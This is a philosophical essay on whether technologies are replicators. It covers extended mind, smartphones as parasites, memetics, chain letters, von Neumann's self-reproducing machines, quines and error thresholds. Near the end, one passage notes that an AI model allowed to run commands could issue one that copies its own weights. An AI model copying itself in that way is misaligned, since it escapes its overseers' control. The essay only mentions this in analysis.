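*Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* considers the extended mind in reverse, with machines whose information processing extends into people. If a website asks its visitors to label photographs so that its software can sort them, the visitors do part of the software's work. By the parity principle, there seems to be no reason to think that only human minds can extend in this way. But even if the visitors are part of the software's processing, they could still exist without the website.

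A laptop can therefore be part of its owner's mind while she relies on it and, at the same time, an extended phenotype of a malicious program using it. Both descriptions can be true because the first is about the owner's thinking and the second is about which code gets copied.

### Parts of us or parasites on us?

Otto decides what goes into his notebook, but phone owners don't decide most of what appears on their screens. The philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks emphasize this difference in a 2025 paper, *Smartphones: Parts of Our Minds? Or Parasites?*. In an article for general readers that ScienceAlert carried, they argue that phones take people's time, attention and personal information for the benefit of technology companies and advertisers.

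Brown and Brooks use "parasite" in the biological sense of a species that lives closely with another and gains at its expense. Their example is the head louse, which feeds only on human blood and makes people itch. They don't claim that phones are always this one-sided. Downes (2025), who writes about education and technology, quotes a milder description from their paper, in which phones are "symbiotic partners" that partly reflect the aims of the companies behind them. *Smartphones*, a news release from the Australian National University, says the comparison with parasites holds "at least some of the time".

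Their criticism applies to the features that led Clark and Chalmers to count the notebook as part of Otto's mind. Brown tells ANU Reporter, the university's magazine, that the lack of friction between people and their phones makes phones useful but can also be exploited. Ready access and automatic endorsement are forms of this lack of friction. They are harmless enough when only Otto writes in his notebook, but more worrying when a company can change the page to sell him something. ANU also reports Brown's view that people need to detect exploitation before they can respond, which is difficult when so much of it is covert.

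Someone who favours the extended mind can accept nearly all of this. The conditions concern how a person relies on an object and don't require that reliance to be wise. Clark and Chalmers raise the case of someone tampering with Otto's notebook, and leave open whether he would believe the new entry. Biological memories can also mislead people and still be part of their minds. A phone might therefore be part of someone's mind and still exploit that person, so the two halves of Brown and Brooks's title may be compatible.

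The difference matters more in law. If devices can be parts of people, damaging or searching one might be more like injuring a person than damaging property. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings could sometimes be morally equivalent to interfering with the person, and Cardiff University's *Mind my extended mind* (2023) raises the question of what legal protection this would imply. Brown and Brooks are more concerned with protecting people from their devices. In their general article, reprinted as *The six-legged smart phone*, they argue that individuals are no match for companies that have so much more information. They point to Australia's ban on social media for under-age users as an example of collective action, and call for limits on addictive features and the sale of personal data.

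The comparison with parasites is useful for explaining who profits from phones, but less so for explaining how phones multiply. A louse that feeds well lays more eggs, while a phone that holds its owner's attention earns money for a company. That attention leads to more phones only if the company's managers decide to make them and factories carry out the decision.

### Generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text or images on request, is a more complicated candidate for part of the mind than a notebook. Clark applied his theory to it in a 2025 paper. In an interview that Downes quotes, Clark keeps to the basic test that information stored elsewhere counts as part of the mind if it is properly integrated with what the biological brain knows. He expects people to get used to the idea as they routinely extend their minds with more personalised AI.

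An AI assistant that someone consulted all day could meet the conditions of constant use and ready access. Automatic endorsement is harder, because users who don't check its answers will sometimes believe its mistakes, and checking means the endorsement isn't automatic. A newly generated paragraph can't meet the condition of past endorsement, because nobody has read it before. Clark and Chalmers were already unsure about that condition, so Clark could drop it. The assistant would then resemble a talkative colleague more than a store of memories, but that need not disqualify it, because Clark and Chalmers allowed that another person could hold some of someone's beliefs, given enough trust and reliance.

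*Generative midtended cognition* (2024) concludes that extension is not quite the right concept for such systems. It proposes "midtention", combining "intention" and "extension", and develops the term with examples from drawing and writing. If an assistant finishes a writer's sentence and the writer keeps the result, the writer has neither looked up a stored thought nor entirely composed the sentence. The paper discusses risks including creative atrophy and alienation from one's own work.

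Millions of people can also use the same AI model, whereas only Otto used his notebook. If the model is part of all their minds, it will keep running when any one of them dies or stops using it. If all of them left, the company would probably switch it off, but for financial reasons.

Clark worries instead about people depending on their tools. He tells New Scientist that "Offloading begets offloading", meaning that people who hand over some mental work may use their brains less and so hand over more. He considers this neither good nor bad in itself, but is concerned about what would happen if a power cut made online services unavailable. People who keep part of their minds in those services need the same electricity and repair crews as the machines do, whereas Otto could still read his notebook during a power cut.

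## Does memetics make machines replicators, or only the ideas behind them?

In memetics, the study of memes, technology might count as a replicator because people copy phone designs much as they copy songs and customs. The difficulty is identifying the replicator, which could be the phone, the design, or an idea in an engineer's head. Writers on memes have defended versions of all three.

### Dawkins's two definitions

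Dawkins (1976) coined the word "meme" for a unit of imitation in *Memes*, the closing chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, by shortening "mimeme", which comes from a Greek root. His examples are tunes, ideas, catch-phrases, clothes fashions and ways of making pots or building arches.

One of his clearest cases is the saddleback, a bird that lives on islands off New Zealand. P. F. Jenkins found about nine distinct songs on one island, and each male sang only one or a few of them. Jenkins compared fathers with sons and found that young males learned their songs from neighbours rather than inheriting them genetically. Occasionally a bird got a song wrong, and some of the new versions stayed stable for years and were learned accurately by younger males.

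In notes to the 1989 edition, Dawkins gives a human example. Robert Burns wrote "For auld lang syne", but nearly everyone sings "For the sake of auld lang syne". Dawkins suggests that the hiss of the "s" and the hard "k" carry over a roomful of singers, so a child who doesn't know the words hears the wrong version more clearly and copies it. If he is right, the mistake is an active replicator, because it spreads by how it sounds, whether or not it pleases or benefits anyone. Dawkins recognises that this is a guess and proposes testing it by having a few people sing "God saves our gracious Queen" to see whether the error catches on.

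In *The Extended Phenotype*, Dawkins tried to settle where memes are by redefining a meme as "a unit of information residing in a brain" (quoted in Álvarez 2005, *Three Memetic Theories of Technology*). Under this definition, words, music, clothes and gestures are effects of memes, as eye colour is an effect of genes.

The biologist John Maynard Smith welcomed the change in *Genes and Memes*, his review of the book. He treats the meme of a limerick as the structure in the brain that stores it, and the spoken limerick as the meme's effect. When one person recites the limerick, a corresponding structure forms in the listener's brain. He adds that this may differ crucially from how genes replicate, as Dawkins had acknowledged. A cell copies a gene directly from the old strand of DNA, but a meme can reach another brain only through its effects.

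By the 1982 definition, machines are not replicators and only the ideas behind them are. Dawkins did not keep to that definition consistently. In one of his 1989 notes, he again describes memes as patterns of wiring that form in one brain after another. In another, he says it was predictable that computers would come to host "self-replicating patterns of information", which he calls memes, and mentions viruses and worms. He admits that he had naively expected the first harmful ones to arise from errors in copying legitimate programs, not from malice. A virus on a floppy disk is not in a brain, so he must be using "meme" more broadly in the second note than in the first.

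### Dennett's wagon

Dennett accepted the broader use. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), in a passage that Álvarez quotes, he writes that a wagon with spoked wheels carries grain or freight and also carries "the brilliant idea of a wagon with spoked wheels from mind to mind". Somebody sees the wagon, works out how the wheels are made, and builds another. Dennett calls tools and buildings vehicles for memes. The meme is information, which can be stored in brains, books or the wagon, and it disappears only if all of these are lost.

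An artifact can let an idea outlast the people who had it. A spoked wheel in a sealed tomb might preserve the idea for centuries, but there will be only one wheel until somebody opens the tomb and makes another. That person also has to know some joinery. They can count the spokes, but they can't tell from the wheel how long the wheelwright seasoned the timber.

Dennett also borrowed biologists' classification of organisms that live on others. Parasites harm their hosts, commensals make little difference to them, and mutualists help them. Memes can be any of these, so an idea may spread without benefiting its carriers. Blackmore's *Memetics does provide a useful way* describes language, music and technology as parasites that have often become symbiotic. As with Butler's machines, what people gain from the copying doesn't show whether it depends on them.

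In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett presents words as the best examples of memes. Listeners sort what they hear into the small set of speech sounds their language uses, so a child and an old man can say the same word in very different voices. He compares most words to wild animals, such as rats and pigeons, that thrive around people but belong to no one. Other memes, such as calculus, are more like livestock. Calculus survives because teachers keep explaining it and correcting their students' mistakes. Most advanced technology seems to resemble calculus in this way, since a design for a jet engine would not last long if nobody looked after it.

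The same book defends what Dennett calls competence without comprehension. Termites build elaborate mounds though none of them understands the plan, and he thinks much of human culture also came to work well before anyone understood why. Children pick up words long before they can define them, so a host evidently doesn't have to understand what it copies, and a computer's lack of understanding doesn't disqualify it as a host.

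Two other writers, William Benzon and Derek Gatherer, reject the idea that memes are in the head. Benzon proposed treating physical culture, including pots, looms, ploughs, transistors and spoken words, as the equivalent of genes, and thoughts as their effects. Gatherer's reason was largely practical, since researchers can count pots but not ideas. He also thought this would remove the need to say what a meme's host is, because artefacts seem to spread independently of their creators.

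Álvarez replies that having to study pots first doesn't mean that pots cause ideas. That seems right. Gatherer's point about hosts is even weaker, because although pots can travel far from the potter, every additional pot needs a potter or a machine.

### The replicator in a stone axe

A knapper makes a hand axe by striking flakes off a lump of flint with another stone until the lump has a point and sharp edges. A learner watches, wastes a lot of flint, and eventually makes similar axes. The replicator might be the axe, the technique, or the form the axes share.

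Benzon's view supports treating the axe itself as the replicator, and an axe modelled on an older one counts as a replicate of it. But the older axe contributes only what the learner can see. Each flake the maker strikes off removes some of the scars left by earlier flakes, so a finished axe is a poor record of how to make one.

Dawkins's list of memes includes ways of making pots but not the pots themselves, which suggests that the technique is the replicator. On this view, the axe is an interactor. If it cuts well, people will want to learn how its maker made it, and the technique will spread as a result.

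The replicator could also be an artifact's form, rather than the artifact itself or the idea behind it. *An Essay in Cognitive Rhetoric* (2013) treats memes as culturally active properties of things in the external world, and concludes that brains can't contain them. A drawing or a plaster cast could have the relevant shape, just as an axe could. But a new piece of flint gets that shape only if someone gives it that shape.

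The technique is probably the best answer for axes, because a person who knows it can replace a lost axe, while a person who has only an axe must first discover a technique. Under all three answers, though, a knapper still has to make the next axe.

Axes might also resemble one another for reasons that have little to do with copying. In *Cultural Attractors* (2011), the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber argues that Palaeolithic hunters who learned about bows and arrows from their elders were trying to shoot well, not to copy their elders. If only a few designs work well, hunters will keep arriving at them. The same could be true of axes, which need a sharp edge and a shape that fits the hand.

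### Copying products and copying instructions

Blackmore distinguishes between copying a product and copying the instructions for making it. A stone toolmaker can copy the product by imitating a finished axe, or copy the instructions by learning the sequence of blows. In replies to readers of her essay on temes, she says that biology mostly copies instructions, that this is the better method, and that memes are rarely copied this way.

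Following a fixed instruction preserves an axe's length better than copying the previous axe. Suppose each knapper copies the length of the previous axe with a typical random error of 2%. Some errors cancel out, so the typical deviation from the first axe grows with the square root of the number of copies, and reaches about 20% after a hundred. If all the knappers instead follow the same instruction, such as a notched stick that gives the right length, the hundredth axe is typically only 2% off.

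Copying a product also passes on damage more easily than copying the method for making it. An axe gets smaller each time its owner resharpens it, so somebody who copies the worn axe will copy the wear, while somebody who learned the blows used to shape it will make a full-sized one.

Biologists call the inheritance of acquired changes Lamarckism, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, and regard it as a mistake about genes. A man who loses a leg doesn't have one-legged children, because the loss doesn't alter his reproductive cells. But Álvarez quotes Maynard Smith and his fellow biologist Eörs Szathmáry, who point out that a listener can improve a limerick and pass on the improved version. Some memeticists find this embarrassing, but Álvarez considers it a strength, since much of culture consists of passing on what people have acquired. The distinction between products and instructions explains much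 of this difference, because changes to a product carry over when someone copies the product but not when someone goes back to the instructions.

Later technologies can be copied in both ways too.

| | Copying the product | Copying the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Stone axe | A knapper imitates a finished axe and works out the blows | A learner picks up the sequence of blows |
| Car | A rival firm takes a car apart and works out how to build it | The company sends its designs to a second factory |
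| Book | A scribe copies the pages of a finished book | A printer makes more books from the same plates |
| Program | A programmer studies what a program does and writes another that behaves like it | A computer copies the file |

For cars, the replicator is the instructions for building them, because an error in the drawings appears in every car built from them, while a dent in one car isn't copied to the next. "The idea behind the car" is a slightly misleading name for these instructions, because probably no engineer knows every part of a modern car. The instructions are spread across drawings, software, tooling and many people's skills, and without the people the rest would not produce a car.

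Blackmore puts printed books in the same class as cars. But copying a finished book works much better than copying a finished car, since everything that matters about the text is on the page. A scribe can copy a text in a language he can't read, and so can a photocopier.

In *What's the matter with memes?*, Aunger describes a book as a template from which readers reconstruct the author's ideas. A book therefore involves two possible replicators with different hosts: the text, which a photocopier alone can multiply, and the ideas, which need readers.

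A program's idea can also spread through people, as when a programmer admires a rival's product and writes something similar. But copying the file spreads more than the idea. Most large programs contain mistakes, including some that nobody has noticed, and the computer copies these too. An unnoticed mistake was never an idea in anyone's brain, so the replicator here can't be only the idea behind the program.

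The file is also a set of instructions that the computer can carry out by itself. If an error in the computer's memory makes the program malfunction, a fresh copy of the original file won't inherit the error. In this respect, copying a program is more like copying a gene than copying an axe.

### Do minds copy at all?

Sperber's main objection is that most culture doesn't spread by replication. He thinks each person who retells "Little Red Riding Hood" keeps some of the story and rebuilds the rest to suit their own abilities and interests. In his view, the story has stayed recognisable through centuries of retelling because these changes tend towards certain versions, which he calls cultural attractors, and not because people copied it faithfully. Someone who had only heard a version in which the wolf eats the girl might well invent a happy ending when retelling it.

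Sperber's earlier chapter, *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), argues more generally that two items can be very similar and causally connected without one having inherited its features from the other. Aunger defines replication much as Godfrey-Smith does, but adds that the source and the copy must coexist for some time. The happy ending meets neither definition, because the teller supplied it.

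*The Trouble with Memes* agrees that culture is rarely transmitted accurately, and attributes much of its stability to how human minds process information. Aunger adds that speech is a very incomplete signal. When somebody says "I love your hairdo" and means the opposite, the listener has to work out the meaning from the situation.

Dawkins anticipated part of this in 1976, when he admitted to being on shaky ground about whether memes are copied accurately, since he had himself changed other scientists' ideas in passing them on. He answered that biologists who explain Darwin's theory differently still share some essential part of it, and that the meme is this shared part. But this makes copying accurate by definition, because anything that varies from person to person no longer belongs to the meme. It also doesn't show that people got the shared part by copying, since people who retell a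 story might each give it the same happy ending independently.

In *The meme's eye view*, Blackmore argues that the existence of memes needs no further proof. People pass on information when they imitate each other, so on her account a second replicator exists, and the interesting question is whether studying it is useful. This doesn't answer Sperber either, because he disputes how much of the information comes from the person being imitated and how much the learner supplies.

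A better reply is that selection can work on imperfect copies. Suppose each knapper in the axe example starts from the previous axe but corrects half of its deviation from the length that best fits the hand. With the same 2% errors, the typical deviation now levels off at about 2.3%, however long the chain becomes. The axes remain alike without accurate copying, as Sperber says. Each one still resembles the axe it was copied from more than it resembles a random axe, which is all that Godfrey-Smith requires for evolution by natural selection.

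The drawback of this reply is that attractors this strong also erode the changes that selection favors. An unusually long axe would pass on only half of its extra length at each step, so about 3% would remain after five. Continued selection would be needed just to preserve earlier gains. As the attraction gets stronger, the shape of human hands and minds explains more of an axe's form, and the history of copying explains less.

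### Culture without replicators

The anthropologist Robert Boyd and his colleague Peter Richerson accept that culture evolves but deny that it needs memes. They define culture as information that people acquire from others and that affects their behaviour, a definition that Claidière and Sperber (2008) discuss in *Defining and explaining culture*. The definition does not require the information to come in units or to survive copying unchanged. Richerson and Boyd state that "cultural variants are not replicators", a line that Blackmore quotes.

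Modelling by Boyd and Joseph Henrich supports them. According to Aunger, the two showed that a population can maintain traditions and accumulate improvements even if each person copies carelessly, as long as people tend to favour particular variants. A long-lived tradition is therefore not evidence of memes.

Blackmore finds it odd that Richerson and Boyd use the phrase "selfish memes" and still reject memetics. Her stronger argument is that a replicator doesn't have to be copied perfectly. Dawkins, in his 1989 notes, makes large claims only for "slightly inaccurate" self-replicating things. The dispute is then about how inaccurate copying can be before the word "replicator" stops being useful. Gil-White, in *Common misunderstandings of memes (and genes)*, blames both sides for taking the comparison with genes too literally. Richerson and Boyd seem to have the better case for most of culture,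 since their account works whether or not copying is accurate.

Other critics complain that memes don't come in distinct units. Dawkins asks whether a symphony is one meme or whether each movement, phrase or chord is. He replies that genes pose the same problem, and that a unit is whatever stretch survives copying well enough for selection to act on it. When a broadcaster adopted a phrase from Beethoven's Ninth Symphony as its call sign, the phrase became a meme in its own right. This reply is reasonable for tunes but less convincing for a political outlook, where it is hard to say which parts are copied together. Blackmore concedes that some memes are not discrete.

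A related complaint is that memes form no clear lines of descent. A child learns a language from parents, friends and television together, so the source of a phrase is seldom clear. Blackmore answers briefly that some memes do form lineages. The saddleback songs are a fair example, since Jenkins could follow a new song from its first appearance to the birds that learned it. They are also unusual, because according to Aunger there is no substantial body of empirical work on memes, with research on birdsong the only exception, and a limited one.

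These objections are about brains and are much weaker when applied to files. Sperber expressly exempts printing and internet forwarding, which he treats as techniques of strict replication. A computer that forwards a message doesn't rework its content. A file has a definite beginning and end, and records can often show which file a copy came from. Programs can include parts copied from other programs, which can tangle their ancestry, but those parts may still match the originals exactly. Critics of memetics have therefore given good reasons to think that a theory about ideas fits computer files better, which is a little surprising.

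### Does a meme need a human host?

Under the 1982 definition, memes are structures in brains, so they cannot exist without brains. If everyone disappeared and computers went on copying files for a year, there would be no human memes left, however many copies the computers made. This conclusion follows from the definition alone and is not evidence of what computers can or cannot do.

Aunger supports this definition but still accepts that there are digital replicators, including computer viruses. He holds that each kind of replicator exists in only one physical medium. If one machine reads a gene and prints its sequence on paper, and another rebuilds the gene from the printout, he denies that the paper was ever a gene, because it could not function as one. By the same reasoning, a computer virus is a replicator in computer memory, not a meme that has moved there from a programmer's brain.

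Aunger's rule about media may be too strict. He allows a music file to change from one digital format to another, partly because both versions are in magnetic memory. But many devices now store files as electric charge, and a program copied to one of them from a magnetic disk runs just as well. A better test seems to be whether each copy still works with the machinery available to it. This would still exclude the printed gene, but it would allow the program.

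Blackmore's broad definition, "whatever is copied is the meme", doesn't require brains and would appear to include anything a computer copies. In *Evolution and Memes*, she ties the meme more narrowly to skills, habits and behaviours that people copy from one another, and her 2010 essay also mentions people imitating each other. This narrower usage is presumably why she gives a separate name, temes, to information that machines copy, vary and select.

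Two writers who disagree about whether a computer worm is a meme may still agree about everything the worm does. Under either definition of "meme", the worm is a replicator and computers make the copies. The definition also doesn't affect whether people must write the worm's next version and repair the machines it runs on.

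## How does digital copying differ from the copying of earlier technologies?

Some technologies were copying themselves thousands of years before computers. Farmers shaped wheat and cattle by choosing which seed to sow and which animals to breed, and bakers breed yeast when they save a piece of dough to raise the next loaf. Wheat, cattle and yeast reproduce without anyone assembling the next generation, as long as people give them soil, fodder or flour.

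People contributed much less to domesticated organisms than to an engine, though. These organisms copy themselves using a genetic system that existed long before farming. Until genetic engineering arrived in the 1970s, nobody could write information such as a recipe into wheat and read it from the next year's crop.

People can write anything on paper, but a page normally does nothing to get itself copied. Chain letters are a partial exception.

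### Chain letters

A chain letter contains an instruction to copy it. Burkardt (2014), in *The Curse in the Mailbox*, reprints one that gives the reader 24 hours to send it on with four copies and threatens bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain. If everyone complied, one letter would become nearly ten million after ten rounds. Most people presumably threw such letters away, but VanArsdale (1998), in *Chain Letter Evolution*, estimates that billions circulated in the century after 1900.

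In *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories* (2003), Bennett, Li and Ma analysed 33 versions of one chain letter as if they were genomes. The letters dated from 1980 to 1995, when photocopiers were common but e-mail was not, and averaged about 2,000 characters. Nearly all were faded photocopies of typescripts. Bennett and his co-authors infer that people photocopied a letter for several generations until it became hard to read, then someone retyped it and made new mistakes. Among them, the 33 letters had 15 titles and 25 names for the supposed original author.

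To work out the family tree, they used file compression, which saves space by storing repeated passages only once. Two letters with a lot in common therefore take up less space compressed together than separately. Suppose two letters shrink to 1,000 characters each when compressed separately, and to 1,250 in total when compressed together. The separate total of 2,000 is 60% larger than the joint one, so their relatedness is 60%. The resulting tree was almost perfect, in that letters with a shared feature nearly always ended up on the same branch.

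The tree shows several patterns that biologists would recognise. The parts a letter needed to spread did not change, while unfamiliar names changed the most, because a typist can't tell from the meaning that a name is wrong. One letter combined features of two branches, so somebody had apparently written it with two letters at hand. In the older versions, a General Welch "lost his life", and the text then mentions "his death". In later ones, Gene Welch "lost his wife", and the text mentions "her death". A typing error could turn "life" into "wife", but someone seems to have understood the new sentence and changed "his" to "her" to match.

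Chain letters vary, spread at different rates and resemble the letters they were copied from, so they meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. But each copy depends on a reader who is superstitious or hopeful enough to make it.

### Presses, looms and wooden blocks

A printing press copies any text accurately and cheaply, but it can't carry out the instructions it prints. If a printer made a thousand copies of a complete manual for building a press, there would still be only one press. The Jacquard loom, invented in France in the early nineteenth century, does follow instructions. Holes in a chain of cards determine which threads it lifts, but the loom produces only cloth and doesn't copy the cards.

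In the late 1950s, the British geneticist Lionel Penrose built objects that copied themselves without following written instructions. *From Idea to Reality*, another chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history of self-reproducing machines, describes his simplest version. Penrose made wooden blocks in two shapes, A and B, and put them in a narrow channel where they could not pass one another. When he shook the channel, the loose blocks collided but never linked. If he first added an A hooked to a B, loose blocks that hit this pair turned so that they hooked together in the same order. If he added a BA pair instead, it produced more BA pairs.

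The new pairs are replicates by Godfrey-Smith's test, because the original pair accounts for their order. However, pairs can differ only in their order, so each carries just one bit of information. Penrose later designed models, inspired by DNA, that allowed chains of any length. A chain of 20 blocks of two kinds can take about a million forms. He also discussed how such chains might act on their surroundings and evolve, although the models he built were mainly about copying.

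The chemist Homer Jacobson built a model railway that could copy a pair of linked cars. A "parent" pair sat on a siding, selected suitable cars as they passed, and switched the points to assemble a second pair on the next siding. Jacobson had put the assembly instructions into every car of one type, so the parent did not need to pass them on, and a change to its instructions would not have reached its offspring.

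### A description used twice

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could both follow instructions and pass them on to the machines it builds. *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (von Neumann, 1951) starts from a puzzle about complexity. Organisms have offspring as complicated as themselves, but a machine that builds another machine seems to need a complete description of it, plus the equipment for following that description. The builder should then be more complicated than what it builds, and each generation simpler than the last.

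Having the machine carry its own description also seems to lead to an infinite regress, because a complete description would apparently have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, and so on.

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a reservoir of loose parts, and thought that about a dozen kinds of part would be enough. It has a constructor, which builds whatever a description specifies, a copier, which duplicates descriptions without interpreting them, and a control unit. The machine also holds a description of these three components, but that description does not describe itself. Reproduction then takes four steps:

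1. The control unit starts the constructor, which follows the description and builds a new constructor, copier and control unit out of loose parts.
2. The control unit starts the copier, which duplicates the description.
3. The control unit puts the duplicate into the new machine.
4. The control unit releases the new machine, which can now do the same.

The machine uses the description twice, once as instructions and once as an object to copy. This stops the regress, because the description doesn't have to mention itself to be copied. Taylor and Dorin compare the design to a Lego kit that can read, carry out and copy its own manual, which is also made of Lego.

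Von Neumann also wanted his machines to be able to evolve. Taylor and Dorin explain that he considered crystals, which spread their own pattern as they grow, a trivial case of self-reproduction, and asked for machines that could pass on mutations. Suppose the machine's description also covers an extra device that plays no part in reproduction. A random change to the section on the copier will probably leave the offspring sterile, but if the change is to the section on the extra device, the offspring can still reproduce and all their descendants inherit the altered device. A scratch on the parent's casing is not inherited, because the constructor works from the description. This is Blackmore's distinction between copying a product and copying the instructions for making it.

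Von Neumann's scheme was a proof of principle, far from a working design. Taylor and Dorin note that it leaves out fuel and any means of repairing damage. He worked out a detailed version on an imaginary grid of squares, but one machine and its description needed about 200,000 squares. Nobody managed to run even a simplified version until 1995, almost forty years after his death.

### One string, two uses

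Von Neumann adapted his scheme from Alan Turing, who had shown in the 1930s that a single computing machine could imitate any other, given a description of that machine. Turing's machine could only write marks on a tape, whereas von Neumann's had to produce more machines.

Modern computers keep programs and data in the same memory and in the same form. A standard Intel processor, for example, returns from a subroutine when it executes the number 195 as an instruction, but a program can also use 195 as an ordinary number in a sum. The same file can therefore be run as instructions or copied as data.

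Programs called quines, which print their own text, show this in miniature. Here is one in the programming language Python:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The program stores the text inside the quotation marks as a template named `c`. The last command fills the gap in the template, marked `%r`, with the template itself, including the quotation marks, and prints the result. By convention, the doubled percent sign prints as a single one. The output is the same 41 characters.

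Like von Neumann's machine, the program uses its description twice, once as a template with a gap to fill and once as the text that goes into the gap unchanged. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) matches the parts of a nearly identical program to the constructor, copier, control unit and description. The match is a little strained, since this program only constructs text on a screen, which somebody still has to save and run.

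A program designed to multiply can include commands that make the operating system, the software that manages the computer, duplicate the program's file and start the duplicate. The program doesn't need a separate template of its text, because the text is already in that file. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the operating system is no more part of the file than a photocopier is part of the page, but the program, unlike the page, can start the copying.

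### How long a text can survive copying

The accuracy of copying limits how much information a replicator can carry. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out this limit in *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules* (1971), a paper on the origin of life.

Suppose people copy the best version of a text *s* times as often as its average rival, and get each character wrong with probability *u*. The chance of copying all *L* characters correctly is (1 − *u*)^*L*. The best version can hold its place only if *s* × (1 − *u*)^*L* is greater than 1, because otherwise errors destroy it faster than its advantage can replace it. For small error rates, this works out as

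*L* < ln(*s*) / *u*

where ln is the natural logarithm. Beyond this length, known as the error threshold, selection can no longer preserve the text, and the population turns into a jumble of faulty versions. *On the origin of the translation system and the genetic code* gives a rule of thumb, which is that the average number of errors per copy should be safely below one.

Suppose a scribe makes one error in every 1,000 characters, and people copy a text twice as often as its rivals. The limit is then 1,000 × ln(2), or about 690 characters, which is a third of the length of a chain letter. If people copied the text ten times as often as its rivals, the limit would rise only to about 2,300. If they still copied it twice as often but the scribe made a tenth as many errors, the limit would rise to about 6,900.

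Scribes nevertheless kept whole books in circulation for centuries, because the simple formula's harsh assumptions don't hold for books. As *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* explains, the formula assumes that every faulty copy is equally bad and that no later error ever undoes an earlier one. But a book with hundreds of spelling mistakes is still readable, and a good scribe will correct some of them. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* makes the more general point that where the threshold lies, and even whether it exists, depends on how harmful the various errors are.

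Copying errors usually do more damage to programs than to books, since one wrong character can stop a program from running. Eigen's error threshold is therefore a better guide to what would happen to code if computers copied it inaccurately. *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines* (2011) applies the threshold to simple model programs that mutate and compete.

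Real computers copy very accurately, partly because they use so few symbols. When a chain letter is photocopied, the smudges are copied along with the words, so each generation is harder to read. A typist who sees a blurred "e" types a sharp one, which removes the blur, though the typist may make a spelling mistake. Computers also replace each symbol with a clean one at every step, and having only two symbols makes them easier to tell apart. Cells benefit from the same principle, because DNA has only four symbols.

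Redundancy removes most of the errors that remain. In the discussion after his lecture, von Neumann imagined a machine that makes one error in ten billion operations and has to perform a trillion of them. It would make about 100 errors, and its answer would be useless. If three such machines compared their results after every operation and accepted the majority result, they would go wrong only if two of them failed on the same operation. The chance of that happening during the whole problem is about one in 33 million. Disks and memory chips use less duplication, storing a few extra digits that let the computer detect and repair damage.

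Suppose, again for illustration, that error correction leaves one mistake in every 10^15 characters. With the same twofold advantage as before, the limit rises from 690 characters to about 690 trillion, or more than a billion books of 500,000 characters each. Copying this accurate produces hardly any accidental variants, so experiments on evolving programs, such as Tierra and Avida, introduce errors on purpose.

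Early life had no engineers to provide error correction. Without proofreading, between one symbol in 100 and one in 1,000 is copied incorrectly, and *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026) puts the longest sequence that can be copied reliably at roughly 100 to 1,000 symbols. A sequence of 100 symbols can encode a protein of only 33 amino acids. *Hypercycle* describes the resulting problem, known as Eigen's paradox, in which a sequence must be longer to encode better copying machinery but cannot be copied reliably at that length without it.

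When a computer program is copied, the hardware and operating system correct errors, so even a tiny virus does not need its own instructions for doing so.

### What the program leaves to its host

Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) argue in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* that self-copying programs in systems such as Tierra mainly copy a description, while the host system does the constructing. The host decodes the instructions, allocates memory and gives each program its turn to run. These programs' offspring therefore share the host's existing constructor, whereas in von Neumann's scheme each offspring gets its own new one.

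Cotler and colleagues also prove that a system can be able to compute anything and still be unable to replicate. Their proof uses a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all change according to the same simple rule. In this one, moving "heads" read and write symbols, and a head working alone can carry out any computation. But a head stops for good if it runs into another head or reaches cells that another head has marked. A head could run a quine to write out its own description, but it could never create or recruit a second head, so the quine would copy the description without copying the head that runs it.

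Computer programs seem to need outside machinery to copy themselves, but they can still be replicators, as viruses and genes are. Von Neumann's machine also relies on somebody to keep its reservoir full of parts. He knew that the result depends on what counts as a part, and warned that if the parts are too large and capable, "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it". For a computer program, the ready-made part is an entire working computer. Jacobson admitted that his trains were "simple assemblies of complex parts", a description that fits computer programs at least as well.

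When yeast multiplies, the new cells can also copy themselves, so the number of copiers grows with the number of copies. Copying a program does not add computers, so the copies have to share the existing machines or spread to others, and a copy that lands on an incompatible processor does nothing. Only something like a factory that could build another factory would remove this limit.

### Differences of degree and of kind

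Digital copying is faster, more accurate and cheaper than earlier kinds of copying, but these are differences of degree. A scribe might need months to copy a long book, while a computer needs a fraction of a second and negligible electricity. Printing had already improved on scribes in all three respects. Differences of degree can still have large effects. A program of several million characters could hardly survive repeated copying by hand, because the rate of copying errors would probably exceed the error threshold for a text of that length.

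Digital copying differs in kind from earlier copying because the copy can operate the copier. A running program can issue the commands that produce its copy, and the copy contains the same commands. Books don't operate printing presses, and the cards in a loom don't make more cards. A chain letter is copied only if someone decides to copy it. Penrose's blocks do help to form the next pair, but they pass on almost no information.

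Yeast genes direct the cell that copies them, so the ability of information to direct its own copying is much older than computers. Digital systems also let people write the information. A programmer can put a game, a set of accounts or a method for breaking into other machines in the same file as the commands for copying it, and every copy will include both. Before genetic engineering, no other technology let people write whatever they wanted into something that could direct its own copying.

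Most files don't have this control. A photograph on a disk does nothing on its own, just like a printed page in a drawer. The weights of a trained AI model, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, also do nothing until another program loads them and does the calculations. If that program also lets the model run commands on the computer, those commands can include one to copy the weights.

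## Do machines now copy, vary and select information without people?

Computers copy information very well, but evolution also requires variation and selection. Blackmore has argued since 2008 that computers are beginning to do all three, and that the information they handle is becoming a new kind of replicator alongside genes and memes.

### From genes to memes to temes

Blackmore writes, "The vehicle of one replicator becomes the replication machinery for the next". Genes build bodies, and bodies that survive pass the genes on. When one species of ape became good at imitation, its members began to copy sounds, gestures and skills from one another. Brains that had evolved under the influence of genes were now copying memes as well. Blackmore thinks something similar is happening again, because the computers people built to store and share their own ideas can also copy information that no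 person has chosen.

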